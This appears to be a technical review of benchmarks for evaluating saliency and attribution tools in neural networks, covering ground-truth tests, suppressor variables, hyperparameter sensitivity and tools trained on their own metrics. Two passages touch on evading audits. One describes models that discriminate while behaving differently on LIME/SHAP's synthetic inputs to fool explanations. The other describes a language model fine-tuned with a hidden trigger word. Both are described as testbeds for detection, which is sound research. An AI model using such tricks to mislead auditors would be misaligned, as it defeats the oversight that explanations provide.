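In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply unit testing, in which programmers check one small function at a time, to saliency tools. For tabular data, they set the weights of small networks by hand, so each network computes a known function exactly. They ran seven tools from the Captum library, including two versions of LIME, on 1,000 inputs per test. The table gives the mean squared error between some of the tools' scores and the expected ones, so lower is better.

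| Tool | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
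| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |

In the interaction test, a category determines how much weight a number gets, as when salary counts for more in one age group than in another. In the conflict test, a switch cancels a number's effect. In the meaningful-zero test, a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would. A tool that multiplies the gradient by the input gives every zero input a score of zero, which explains its large error on this test.

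All the tools handle the weighted sum, but none performs best on every test. Lee and colleagues don't claim a definitive ranking. Their more useful result is a list of the situations in which each tool fails.

Even in these tests, some of the errors depend on how the expected score is defined. Suppose that a salary of 2 has a weight of 3 if a category is 1 and a weight of 1 if it is 0. With the category at 1, the output is 6. Setting the salary to zero removes all 6, and multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 6. A Shapley tool that starts from zeros averages over both orders of adding the inputs. Adding the salary first raises the output by 2, and adding it after the category raises it by 6, so the salary gets 4 and the category gets 2. Lee and colleagues derive their expected scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The Shapley tools divide the credit in a different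 but defensible way, which probably accounts for their errors in the interaction column.

The clearest success of XAI-Units was finding a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. In one test, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they can't affect the classification. DeepLIFT should ignore them, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Moving the step reduced the error to 0.000. In a ranking by deletion score, the same fault would have looked like a weakness of DeepLIFT itself.

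### A feature that the model needs but that says nothing about the label

The misleading pixels in XAI-TRIS are suppressor variables. Like the 12 uninformative features in the ROAR experiment, they have no statistical connection with the label on their own but let the model cancel noise in other features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the simplest case, in which the label z is either 1 or −1 and the model has two inputs:

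x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Here η is noise. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z. Suppose the noise is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and a deletion test replaces a feature with its average, 0.

| Label | x₁ | x₂ | Output, both intact | Output, x₁ replaced | Output, x₂ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
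| −1 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 3 | −4 |

Each value of x₂ occurs once with each label, so x₂ alone does not predict the label. Yet replacing x₂ reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the sign of the output now depends on the noise. Replacing x₁ has the same effect. A deletion test that tracks accuracy therefore gives the same score to a map that ranks x₂ first as to one that ranks x₁ first. Replacing a third feature that the model ignores would not change its accuracy, so a map that ranked x₂ equal to that feature would tend to score worse. Removing x₁ increases the squared error by 10, and removing x₂ increases it by 9.

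Wilming and colleagues derive the general result for two features whose noise is only partly shared. For the best linear model with weights scaled to length 1, removing the suppressor raises the squared error by

α²c²s₁²

where c is the correlation between the two noises, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁, and α is the weight of x₁. The result is above zero whenever the noises are correlated at all. The plain gradient also marks the suppressor, since the weights in the example are 1 and −1. An older method called Pattern doesn't. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

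Suppressors are easy to imagine in practice. In the 2026 paper *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a saliency tool marks age as important. In a photograph, a network could use a patch of background to estimate how bright the scene is, which would help it judge the object. It is unclear how much suppressors distort maps in real use. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls the extent "hard to estimate" and likely to differ between fields.

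### Two meanings of a correct map

Haufe and colleagues regard a mark on a suppressor as an error. They want tools to give non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. They show that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the deletion test all lack this property. A doctor who saw age marked might wrongly conclude that age is a sign of the disease, or distrust a model that was using age sensibly.

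The opposing view is that a faithful map must show what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues made part of this view an axiom for Integrated Gradients. If two inputs differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the example, the inputs (4, 0) and (4, 3) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 4 and 1. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for x₂, which the association property forbids, so no tool can satisfy both on this model.

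Haufe and colleagues ask which features carry information about the label, which matters to a biologist looking for signs of a disease. Their opponents ask instead which inputs the model's output depends on. A hospital would need to know about this dependence if the sensor measuring x₂ might break, because the model would then be right only half the time.

Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using" a feature has a clear meaning. In the data, a change in the noise alters x₁ and x₂ together, and the output stays the same. The output moves only if one is changed while the other is held fixed, which creates a pair of values that the data never contain. This is a good objection to deletion tests, which create such pairs. But broken sensors and tampering also change one input at a time, so the dependence is real and some users need to know about it.

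The association property is an imperfect standard. A tool could satisfy it by giving every feature a score of zero, or by marking a feature that the model ignores but that is associated with the label. The property also rules out some correct marks. In the XOR problem, a pixel of the T is bright half the time and dark half the time in both classes, so it has no association with the label on its own, and only the combination of T and L does. The right answer in XAI-TRIS includes both pieces, so a tool that gave it would break the property. (Clark, Wilming and Haufe avoid the contradiction by also accepting features that are associated with the label "by construction".) *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same point using the product of two features, though it agrees that marks on suppressors are a problem.

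Haufe and colleagues also make a broader demand that is hard to fault. They want developers to find out what users need to know, formally define a correct answer, and only then design a tool and test it on data with known answers. Most developers instead start with an algorithm and look for evidence afterwards. A formal definition would at least let readers see which of the two questions a score is meant to answer.

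Developers can still tune a tool to a benchmark whose target is formally defined. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) present PatternLocal, which adjusts the output of tools such as LIME to remove marks on suppressors. It consistently beat other tools on the XAI-TRIS benchmark, where they describe optimising settings extensively. Haufe helped to create both the benchmark and the tool, and both treat marks on suppressors as errors. The result shows that PatternLocal achieves its aim on these pictures, but it is no evidence that its maps are better for somebody who wants to know what the output depends on.

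### AXE: scoring maps without a right answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that evaluators should stop comparing maps with ideal ones. Under their three principles, a score should allow the best explanation to differ between inputs and between models, and should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data. Comparing a map with an object's outline breaks the second principle, since the outline is the same for every model. Deletion tests break the third by using unrealistic inputs.

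Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features that a tool ranks highest predict the model's output. It is meant for tables of data and works as follows:

1. For each input, take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
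4. Report how often the prediction is right.

(The printed algorithm doesn't exclude the input from its own neighbours. Taken literally, almost any map would be perfect at k = 1, so the code presumably leaves the input out.)

In one example, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), neighbours on the first feature come from the two clusters on the right, where the model outputs 1, so AXE is about 1.0. Neighbours on the second feature come from the two upper clusters, where the model outputs 1 in one and 0 in the other, so AXE is about 0.5. A rival score adds random noise to the marked feature and measures how much the output changes. It is 0 for both features until the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary, and by then many of the altered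 points no longer resemble the data.

Attackers can disguise a model that decides by race or gender by changing its behaviour only on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. The model still discriminates against real people, but the tool marks a harmless feature as important. In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues tested ten such cases with data on credit and crime. AXE scored the true feature above the harmless ones in all ten cases, the noise-based score in seven, and a companion score, which alters the unmarked features, in three. In one credit model, AXE gave 1.000 to the true feature and 0.680 to the harmless one, while the noise-based score gave 0.032 and 0.148.

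This is a strong result, but it doesn't support giving up known answers, because Rawal and colleagues could count AXE's successes only by knowing which feature each model used. Their argument also fits tests that use an object's outline, which is the same for every model, much better than it fits SMERF or XAI-Units. The right answers in SMERF change with the network's rule and the objects in the picture, and those in XAI-Units come from the function the network computes.

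They also object that common agreement scores can't distinguish a model with weights of (0.99, 0.01) from one with weights of (0.99, 0.98), because the first feature ranks higher in both. That is a fault of scores that keep only ranks or signs, and the squared error in XAI-Units would separate the two models. AXE has the same fault, since it uses only the order of the features. For a given model and dataset, it can't distinguish an explanation of (0.99, 0.01) from one of (0.51, 0.49).

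A more serious problem is that AXE measures how well features predict the model's output, which can differ from how much the model uses them. Suppose a model decides by race, and postcode predicts race almost perfectly in the data. A map that marked postcode would score nearly as well as one that marked race, so AXE could miss the deception. In the experiment, the harmless features scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so they were easy to tell from the true one. AXE also gives x₂ in the suppressor example a score of about 0.5 with n = 1, because inputs with similar noise can have either label. AXE is therefore closer to the question that Haufe and colleagues ask, but with the model's output in place of the label. In an XOR problem, either feature alone scores no better than an irrelevant one, so n has to be at least 2.

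In January 2026, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues restated the argument in terms of groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They say that judging explanations against a fixed right answer hides the differences between the models in such a group. But AXE receives only the data, the explanations and the model's predictions. If one model used race and another used postcode, and both made the same prediction for everybody in the dataset, any given explanation would get the same AXE score for both, though a test with known answers could separate the two models.

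### From built problems to photographs

A network trained on photographs has far more clues to choose from than one trained on boxes and letters, and it may combine or duplicate them in ways nobody planned. Success on an artificial problem may therefore not carry over to photographs. Kim and colleagues moved closer to real pictures by replacing SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Scores generally fell, and on the worst combination of objects every tool scored far below 0.5, even under the simple rules.

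The black background probably helped some of the tools. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives a black background a score of exactly zero, which the plain gradient does not guarantee. Integrated Gradients loses this advantage when the background is a stadium.

Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF's scores give a rough upper bound on how well a tool will do in more complicated settings. XAI-Units offers some evidence against this as a general rule. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks as their handwritten ones. In the conflict test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the handwritten network to 0.060 on the trained ones. The error of Shapley value sampling rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so Integrated Gradients overtook it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handwritten network concentrates the conflict in a few neurons whose gradient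 is zero, while training spreads it over many. So a tool can fail on a handwritten model because of how the model was written. Most other errors rose on the trained networks, but some of the increase may come from the networks themselves, which didn't follow the intended function perfectly.

The same uncertainty affects their image test, in which the network has to recognise shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that don't predict the label. Three tools put 94% to 96% of their total on the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. The tools may work less well on transformers, or the transformer may have used the background. Nobody wrote these networks by hand, so we don't know which features they use, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

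Other tests combine a realistic part with an artificial one. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses 574 ImageNet photographs, but replaces the network with a formula that gives the visible share of a marked region. If 400 of the region's 1,000 pixels are visible, the output is 0.4. Every pixel in the region therefore counts equally and none can replace another, unlike in the starfish photograph, where any of four areas was enough. Tools like Grad-CAM can't be tested this way because there is no network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) trains a real network to recognise circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It assumes that the network uses the whole shape, although a network could tell a square from a circle by a single corner.

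Lee and colleagues used the largest model in these tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. One version did this more reliably but got worse at other tasks. On that version, a tool that removes one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 for finding the trigger, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. On the less altered version, the scores were 0.078 and −0.006. The five tools ranked in the same order on both versions, which is encouraging for rankings. But the top-scoring tool's method closely matches how the trigger works, and no tool did well on the version that behaved more like an ordinary language model.

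The most worrying evidence comes from real photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their score, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

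If the tools showed what a network had learned, they should have marked the watermark much more strongly for these networks than for the others, but all five tools marked it strongly for all the networks. Whether a picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the tools marked that area, while the kind of training explained at most 3%.

Some of those marks may be correct, because the watermark did affect the output of networks trained without it. They did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (0.87, down from 0.90). But networks trained on pictures where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs did almost as well with it as without it, and the tools still marked it. A benchmark that adds a conspicuous object and scores tools on finding it could therefore give high scores to tools that mark anything conspicuous. SMERF guards against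 this by adding objects that are just as visible as the relevant ones but have no effect on the label, and a test on photographs could do the same.

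## How much a tool's settings change its score

Even when a test has a known answer, the score applies only to the configuration tested, not to the method in general. LIME, for example, produces different maps of the same photograph depending on the number of superpixels, the number of samples and the random seed. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such choices change the maps and their scores.

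The study covered seven tools. Two of them, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, have no settings. The other five were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Sliding Patch and Meaningful Perturbation. Sliding Patch moves a grey square across the picture and records how much the model's confidence changes at each position. Meaningful Perturbation, a forerunner of Extremal, searches step by step for the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the confidence close to zero.

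The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand tiny pixel changes that an attacker might make. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classify correctly. They changed one setting at a time and scored the maps by insertion, deletion and localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. The table gives some results for the ordinary ResNet-50. A similarity of 1 means identical maps. The number after ± is the standard deviation of each photograph's score as the setting changes, averaged over all the photographs.

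| Setting changed | Similarity of maps | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.785 | 0.263 ± 0.114 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| Sliding Patch: 52 to 54 pixels wide | 0.963 | 0.465 ± 0.118 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Sliding Patch: 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.824 | 0.416 ± 0.283 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.555 | 0.295 ± 0.157 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
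| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.722 | 0.265 ± 0.189 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |

Changing the patch width by one pixel hardly alters the map but changes the localisation error considerably. Bansal and colleagues put the spread at about 10% of the mean, but their table shows about 10 percentage points, which is a quarter of the mean for both ResNet-50 (0.118 on a mean of 0.465) and GoogLeNet (0.093 on 0.352). Localisation tests usually count each picture as a hit or a miss, so a tiny change in a borderline map can change the result. Insertion has no such threshold, and its spread is only 4% of the mean.

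The similarity of two maps is a poor guide to the difference in their scores. Changing LIME's seed alters its maps more than changing Sliding Patch's patch width between 5 and 53 pixels alters its maps, yet the change in width moves the insertion score more than three times as much as the change in seed.

No patch width is right for every picture. Bansal and colleagues showed this with tennis balls on an empty background. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball didn't affect the model's confidence. Using one width for a whole dataset therefore favours objects of a certain size.

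The classifier also affects how much scores vary. On average, the accuracy scores of maps varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. In one example, Meaningful Perturbation converged within about 10 steps for the robust ResNet, but its map for the ordinary ResNet was still fluctuating after 400. The default is 300 steps, so the user's map for the ordinary network depends partly on when the search stops.

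A setting that produces cleaner maps can also hide differences between models. When Bansal and colleagues averaged SmoothGrad over a larger number of noisy copies of each image, its maps for the ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps. A user who tuned SmoothGrad by eye might conclude that the two networks rely on the same parts of an image.

### Single maps and dataset averages

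The spreads in the table are for single pictures, but benchmarks rank tools by their average score over many pictures, where random variation mostly cancels out. If changing LIME's seed moves each picture's insertion score by about 0.04, up for some and down for others, the average over 1,735 pictures moves by only about 0.04/√1,735, or 0.001. A different seed would therefore almost never change LIME's place in a benchmark, though it could matter a great deal to a doctor looking at one map of one scan.

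Other settings shift the scores of most pictures in the same direction, so their effect remains after averaging. Bansal and colleagues calculated the average score for each value of a setting, then measured the spread of those averages. For LIME's insertion score, changing the number of superpixels produced a spread 130.5 times as large as changing the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of steps produced a spread 74 times as large as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius produced one 16.6 times as large.

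These ratios are large partly because changing the seed barely changes the average score. If a seed affects different pictures independently, a ratio of 130.5 implies that the number of superpixels changes LIME's average insertion score by roughly 0.14. RISE led LIME by 0.033 in the first comparison scored by insertion, so the number of superpixels could matter more than the choice between the two tools. The ratios also depend on the range of values tested. Bansal and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation for between 10 and 450 steps, and few users would stop the search after 10.

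A benchmark's ranking can change only if the tools' average scores change. The result for a one-pixel change in patch width therefore shows that single maps are unreliable, but not that the ranking would change. A tool can also have a steady average while giving each user a different map every time, and a benchmark that reports only averages would not show this.

### How tuning inflates a score

Developers who know that settings matter will try several and keep the best. Some of the resulting improvement is real, but some is luck, because a score measured on a limited number of pictures contains some error, and choosing the highest score favours settings whose error happened to raise their score.

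Suppose a developer tries ten configurations of a new tool, all with a true score of 0.600, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A configuration chosen in advance would score 0.600 on average. The highest of the ten scores would average about 0.615, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer runs an equally good rival only once, the new tool will appear to lead by about 0.015 on average.

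| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 0 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of settings tried, so even a casual search produces much of it. It is also proportional to the error of the average score, which makes small test sets risky. If the scores of single pictures have a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of the average is about 0.01 with 1,000 pictures, and trying ten settings inflates the score by about 0.015. With 100 pictures, the error is about 0.03 and the inflation about 0.046. With 50,000 pictures, the inflation is only about 0.002.

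In practice, the errors are rarely independent. If the developer tests every configuration on the same pictures and these happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. This shared error doesn't affect which configuration comes first, so it adds nothing to the inflation. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, for example, the inflation from ten tries falls by half, to about 0.008.

The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of pictures and report its score on another. Chance errors that raised the score on the first set don't carry over to the second, so the reported score is right on average. Without this split, readers can't tell how much of a score is luck, and this is true of the score for CET's single configuration.

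### Equal effort and default settings

A comparison is unfair if the developer tunes only one of the tools, even if the test pictures are separate from those used for tuning. Suppose two tools are equally good, and the true scores of each tool's configurations vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the developer finds the best of 20 configurations for one tool and runs the other in a single arbitrary configuration, the tuned tool will lead by about 0.037 on average. The lead is real, so it will reappear on new pictures, but it comes from the tuning, and the other tool would have gained just as much from the same effort.

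An equal tuning budget deals with this problem, although "equal" can mean the same number of tries or the same computing time. Giving every tool 20 tries favours a tool with one setting over a tool with five. Giving every tool the same computing time favours fast tools such as Grad-CAM, which can explain a picture in one pass through the network, whereas RISE needs thousands. Either rule is defensible if the paper states it. A graph of each tool's best score against the number of tries would be more informative, since readers could compare the tools at the number of tries they have time to run.

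Searching for good settings can take too much computation to be practical. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for tools that score training examples instead of pixels. The standard tests of these tools compare their scores with the results of retraining the model on parts of the data, which can take hundreds or thousands of retrainings. Existing benchmarks largely reuse the settings from the papers that introduced the tools. The problem is milder for ROAR, which trains 25 networks per dataset to score one configuration of a saliency tool, so trying ten configurations would take 250 networks per dataset.

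Evaluators often use default settings instead, which takes no effort and prevents them from choosing settings that suit their own tool. But someone tuned the defaults too, as with ReX. Meaningful Perturbation by default starts its search from a circular mask large enough to remove 99% of the confidence that blurring the whole picture would remove. Bansal and colleagues argue that this favours ImageNet, where the object is usually the focus of the picture. This default would help the tool on a benchmark of ImageNet photographs and hurt it on one with objects near the edges.

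### Which layer the tool explains

A less obvious setting is the part of the network that a tool explains. Grad-CAM normally explains only the few steps between the last convolutional layer and the output, whereas Integrated Gradients traces the output back to the pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) argues that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier, and that a fair comparison must apply every tool at the same layer.

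A saliency tool can be applied at a later layer by treating the earlier part of the network as fixed preprocessing and explaining only the rest. One study tested the tools at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. Each test picture was a 2 × 2 grid of photographs from different classes, all of which the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. A map's score is the share of the sum of its positive values that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that spread its positive values evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

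At the input, the gradient tools were nearly as likely to mark the wrong photographs as the right one, so they looked much worse than Grad-CAM at its usual layer. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues conclude that the gap between methods "narrows considerably" at the same layer, and practically disappears for some. Grad-CAM also did very badly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead over Integrated Gradients therefore comes from the layer and not from how it calculates scores.

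RISE did poorly at every layer. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, because a pixel outside the correct photograph gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels inside it. But their comparison equalised only the layer, not the number of samples, and they ran RISE with 1,000 masks, far fewer than its developers had used.

A simple blur also closed the gap. Rao and colleagues smoothed the maps that Integrated Gradients had made at the input of VGG11. The smoothed maps beat Grad-CAM's maps from the last layer, even though the Integrated Gradients maps explained the whole network. After smoothing, the two tools also tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

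Blurring can improve a score without making a map more faithful, as it did in ROAR, so this result needs some caution. Rao and colleagues suggest why it might help here. In a network made of linear pieces, the gradient multiplied by the input gives each pixel's contribution, and adding these up over a region gives its total effect (ignoring constants). A blur does roughly this addition, so positive and negative noise cancels out. They also found that blurring this tool's maps did not consistently improve scores on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the activations and scrambles the signs of the contributions. If blurry maps simply scored higher on the grid test, blurring should have helped there too.

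In the grid test, nobody knows which parts of the grid the network used. Its output for one breed of dog may depend partly on a photograph of another breed elsewhere in the grid. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate output for each, so the other three can't affect the result. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could have influenced the output, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid and so can't distinguish them. The gradient tools scored almost perfectly, because a photograph with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero.

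Whether to compare tools at the same layer depends on the purpose. Someone choosing software wants to know how good each tool's maps are at its best layer, and Grad-CAM's usual layer is a legitimate part of its design. Someone deciding which method to develop further needs to compare them at the same layer, because otherwise they may credit Grad-CAM's formula with an advantage that other tools could get by changing one setting.

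An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found similar trends across the full depth of seven networks. It also added layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs according to rules that the user chooses. This tool scored higher than all the others at every layer, but the main comparison included only one configuration of it. A further experiment varied gamma, a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and found the score "highly sensitive" to it. The winning configuration corresponds to an infinite gamma, while a common choice is 0.25. The paper points out that the grid test especially suits a configuration that passes back only positive contributions, because the test counts only positive scores.

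### Tools trained on the measures that judge them

A developer can also train a neural network to produce maps that score well, instead of trying ten configurations. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network to raise the score. Testing on separate pictures reveals gains that came from luck, but not gains that came from weaknesses in the measure, because those weaknesses are the same on every picture.

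In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) use ten faithfulness measures both to train their tool and to test it. For image tasks, they run 14 existing tools on each picture and remove near-duplicate maps. They then score the remaining maps on all ten measures and discard any map in roughly the bottom seventh on any one of them. A transformer learns to imitate the maps that are left. Later in training, the emphasis shifts to making the summed scores of a group of patches correlate with the change in the model's output when that group is removed.

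DeepFaith had or shared the best average rank over the ten measures on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables. On both news-classification tasks, it tied with Occlusion, a much simpler tool that removes one piece of the input at a time. The ten measures also overlap. On eye scans classified by the DeiT transformer, the scores for region perturbation and iterative removal of features are almost exactly 1 minus the deletion score for every tool, so an average over the ten measures counts the deletion test about three times.

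Guo and colleagues justify their approach with a theorem. They assume that a model has a map whose scores, summed over any group of patches, correlate as well as possible with the effect of removing that group. They prove that this map is the best possible on all ten measures, and treat it as a theoretical ground truth.

Some models have no such map. The earlier "bus" model, for example, needs either both headlights or both wheels, so removing one of each changes its answer, but removing a matching pair doesn't. Each mixed pair would therefore need a higher total score than either matching pair. No set of scores can satisfy this, because the four parts can be split into two mixed pairs or two matching pairs, and their scores add up to the same total either way. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model.

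The rivals' settings raise further doubts. Guo and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with only 10 samples per input, whereas LIME's published code uses 1,000. Even if KernelSHAP had scored only the 196 patches that DeepFaith scores in a picture, it would have had to estimate 196 coefficients from ten results. Oddly, it still came second on the eye scans with DeiT, where its deletion score beat DeepFaith's (0.314 to 0.356). On the same kind of scans with a ResNet, it was among the worst. Such erratic results suggest that the measures, the rivals' settings or both are unreliable. (The appendix also prints identical scores for two different image tasks, so at least one of those tables is wrong.)

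Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, went further and trained a tool called AHA directly on the deletion and insertion scores. The difficulty is that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A small change in a map usually leaves the order as it was, so it gives training no hint about which way to go. AHA's developers therefore replace the order with a soft version, in which a region can be, say, 70% in first place and 30% in second. The scores then change smoothly with the map, and training can minimise

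deletion score − insertion score

on ImageNet's training pictures. To stop AHA from exploiting single pixels that happen to upset the classifier, they rank whole squares during training and vary the size of the squares at random.

AHA was tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with a vision transformer, and the results were averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements for removed pixels. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473, slightly below the 0.496 of TIS, a tool that removes groups of patches from the transformer's input. AHA surpassed TIS, with 0.527, only after three further rounds of training on each test picture. This extra training improves each map using essentially the same formula that is then used to score it.

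Schinagl and colleagues ran extra tests to show that their results are "not mere artefacts of the optimization objective". They used a subset of 5,000 pictures for ROAD and for MAS, a variant of the deletion and insertion tests that also accounts for the size of the scores. They also measured how well the maps matched outlines of objects, using a second transformer. The table gives the results for AHA without the extra training on test pictures. Higher is better in every column. For each picture, MDA, another rival, searches for the map with the best deletion and insertion scores.

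| Tool | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS | Overlap with object (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 | 0.535 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.702 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 | 0.667 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 on the measure AHA was trained on to 0.012 on ROAD. MDA, which also optimises deletion and insertion, drops from second place to third. Both changes would be expected if the tools owed part of their success to how the training measure removes pixels. AHA still does well on all the tests, so its maps are clearly not just fitted to a single score.

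The extra tests don't establish whether the maps are faithful. ROAD and MAS remove or add pixels in ranked order, as the training measure does, so they share many of its faults, including the trouble with redundant evidence. The outlines show where the object is, not what the network used. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion remain proxies and depend on the replacement value.

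They also checked AHA's own settings, which few developers do. Training it with squares of a fixed size instead of random sizes gave scores between 0.671 and 0.710, compared with 0.715 for the chosen configuration. Changing how soft the ranking was gave 0.703 to 0.710. Every variant beat MDA's 0.624, so AHA's lead on this measure doesn't depend on which of these settings was chosen.

In their most telling experiment, they added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and retrained the classifier, so a correct map should mark the circle. The retrained classifier correctly labelled all sunglasses with a circle. AHA, which had learned to explain the original classifier, at first marked the features that usually identify sunglasses and missed the circle. It found the circle only after up to five rounds of further training with the retrained classifier. Without those rounds,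 AHA doesn't use the classifier when it makes a map, and neither does DeepFaith. If a classifier changes after such a tool has learned to explain it, the tool will keep producing plausible maps of the old one.

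## Adding simple rivals: edge detectors and similar training images

A saliency tool can also come first because the comparison left out a rival that would have beaten it. The missing rival can be as simple as an edge detector, which marks where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector can outline a bird without running the classifier, so its output can't explain why the classifier chose the label "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) put an edge detector's output beside the maps of well-known saliency tools for three photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly like it. Anyone who trusts those maps because they trace the bird has the same reason to trust the edge detector.

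### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to find tools whose maps depend too little on the network. In the first, they replaced the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step, they compared the tool's new map of a picture with its original one. If the map stays the same when the whole network is random, it can't help find a fault in the trained network.

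The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed; their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM's map. Three years later, Chockler and colleagues still included guided backpropagation among the four rivals they added to their comparison.

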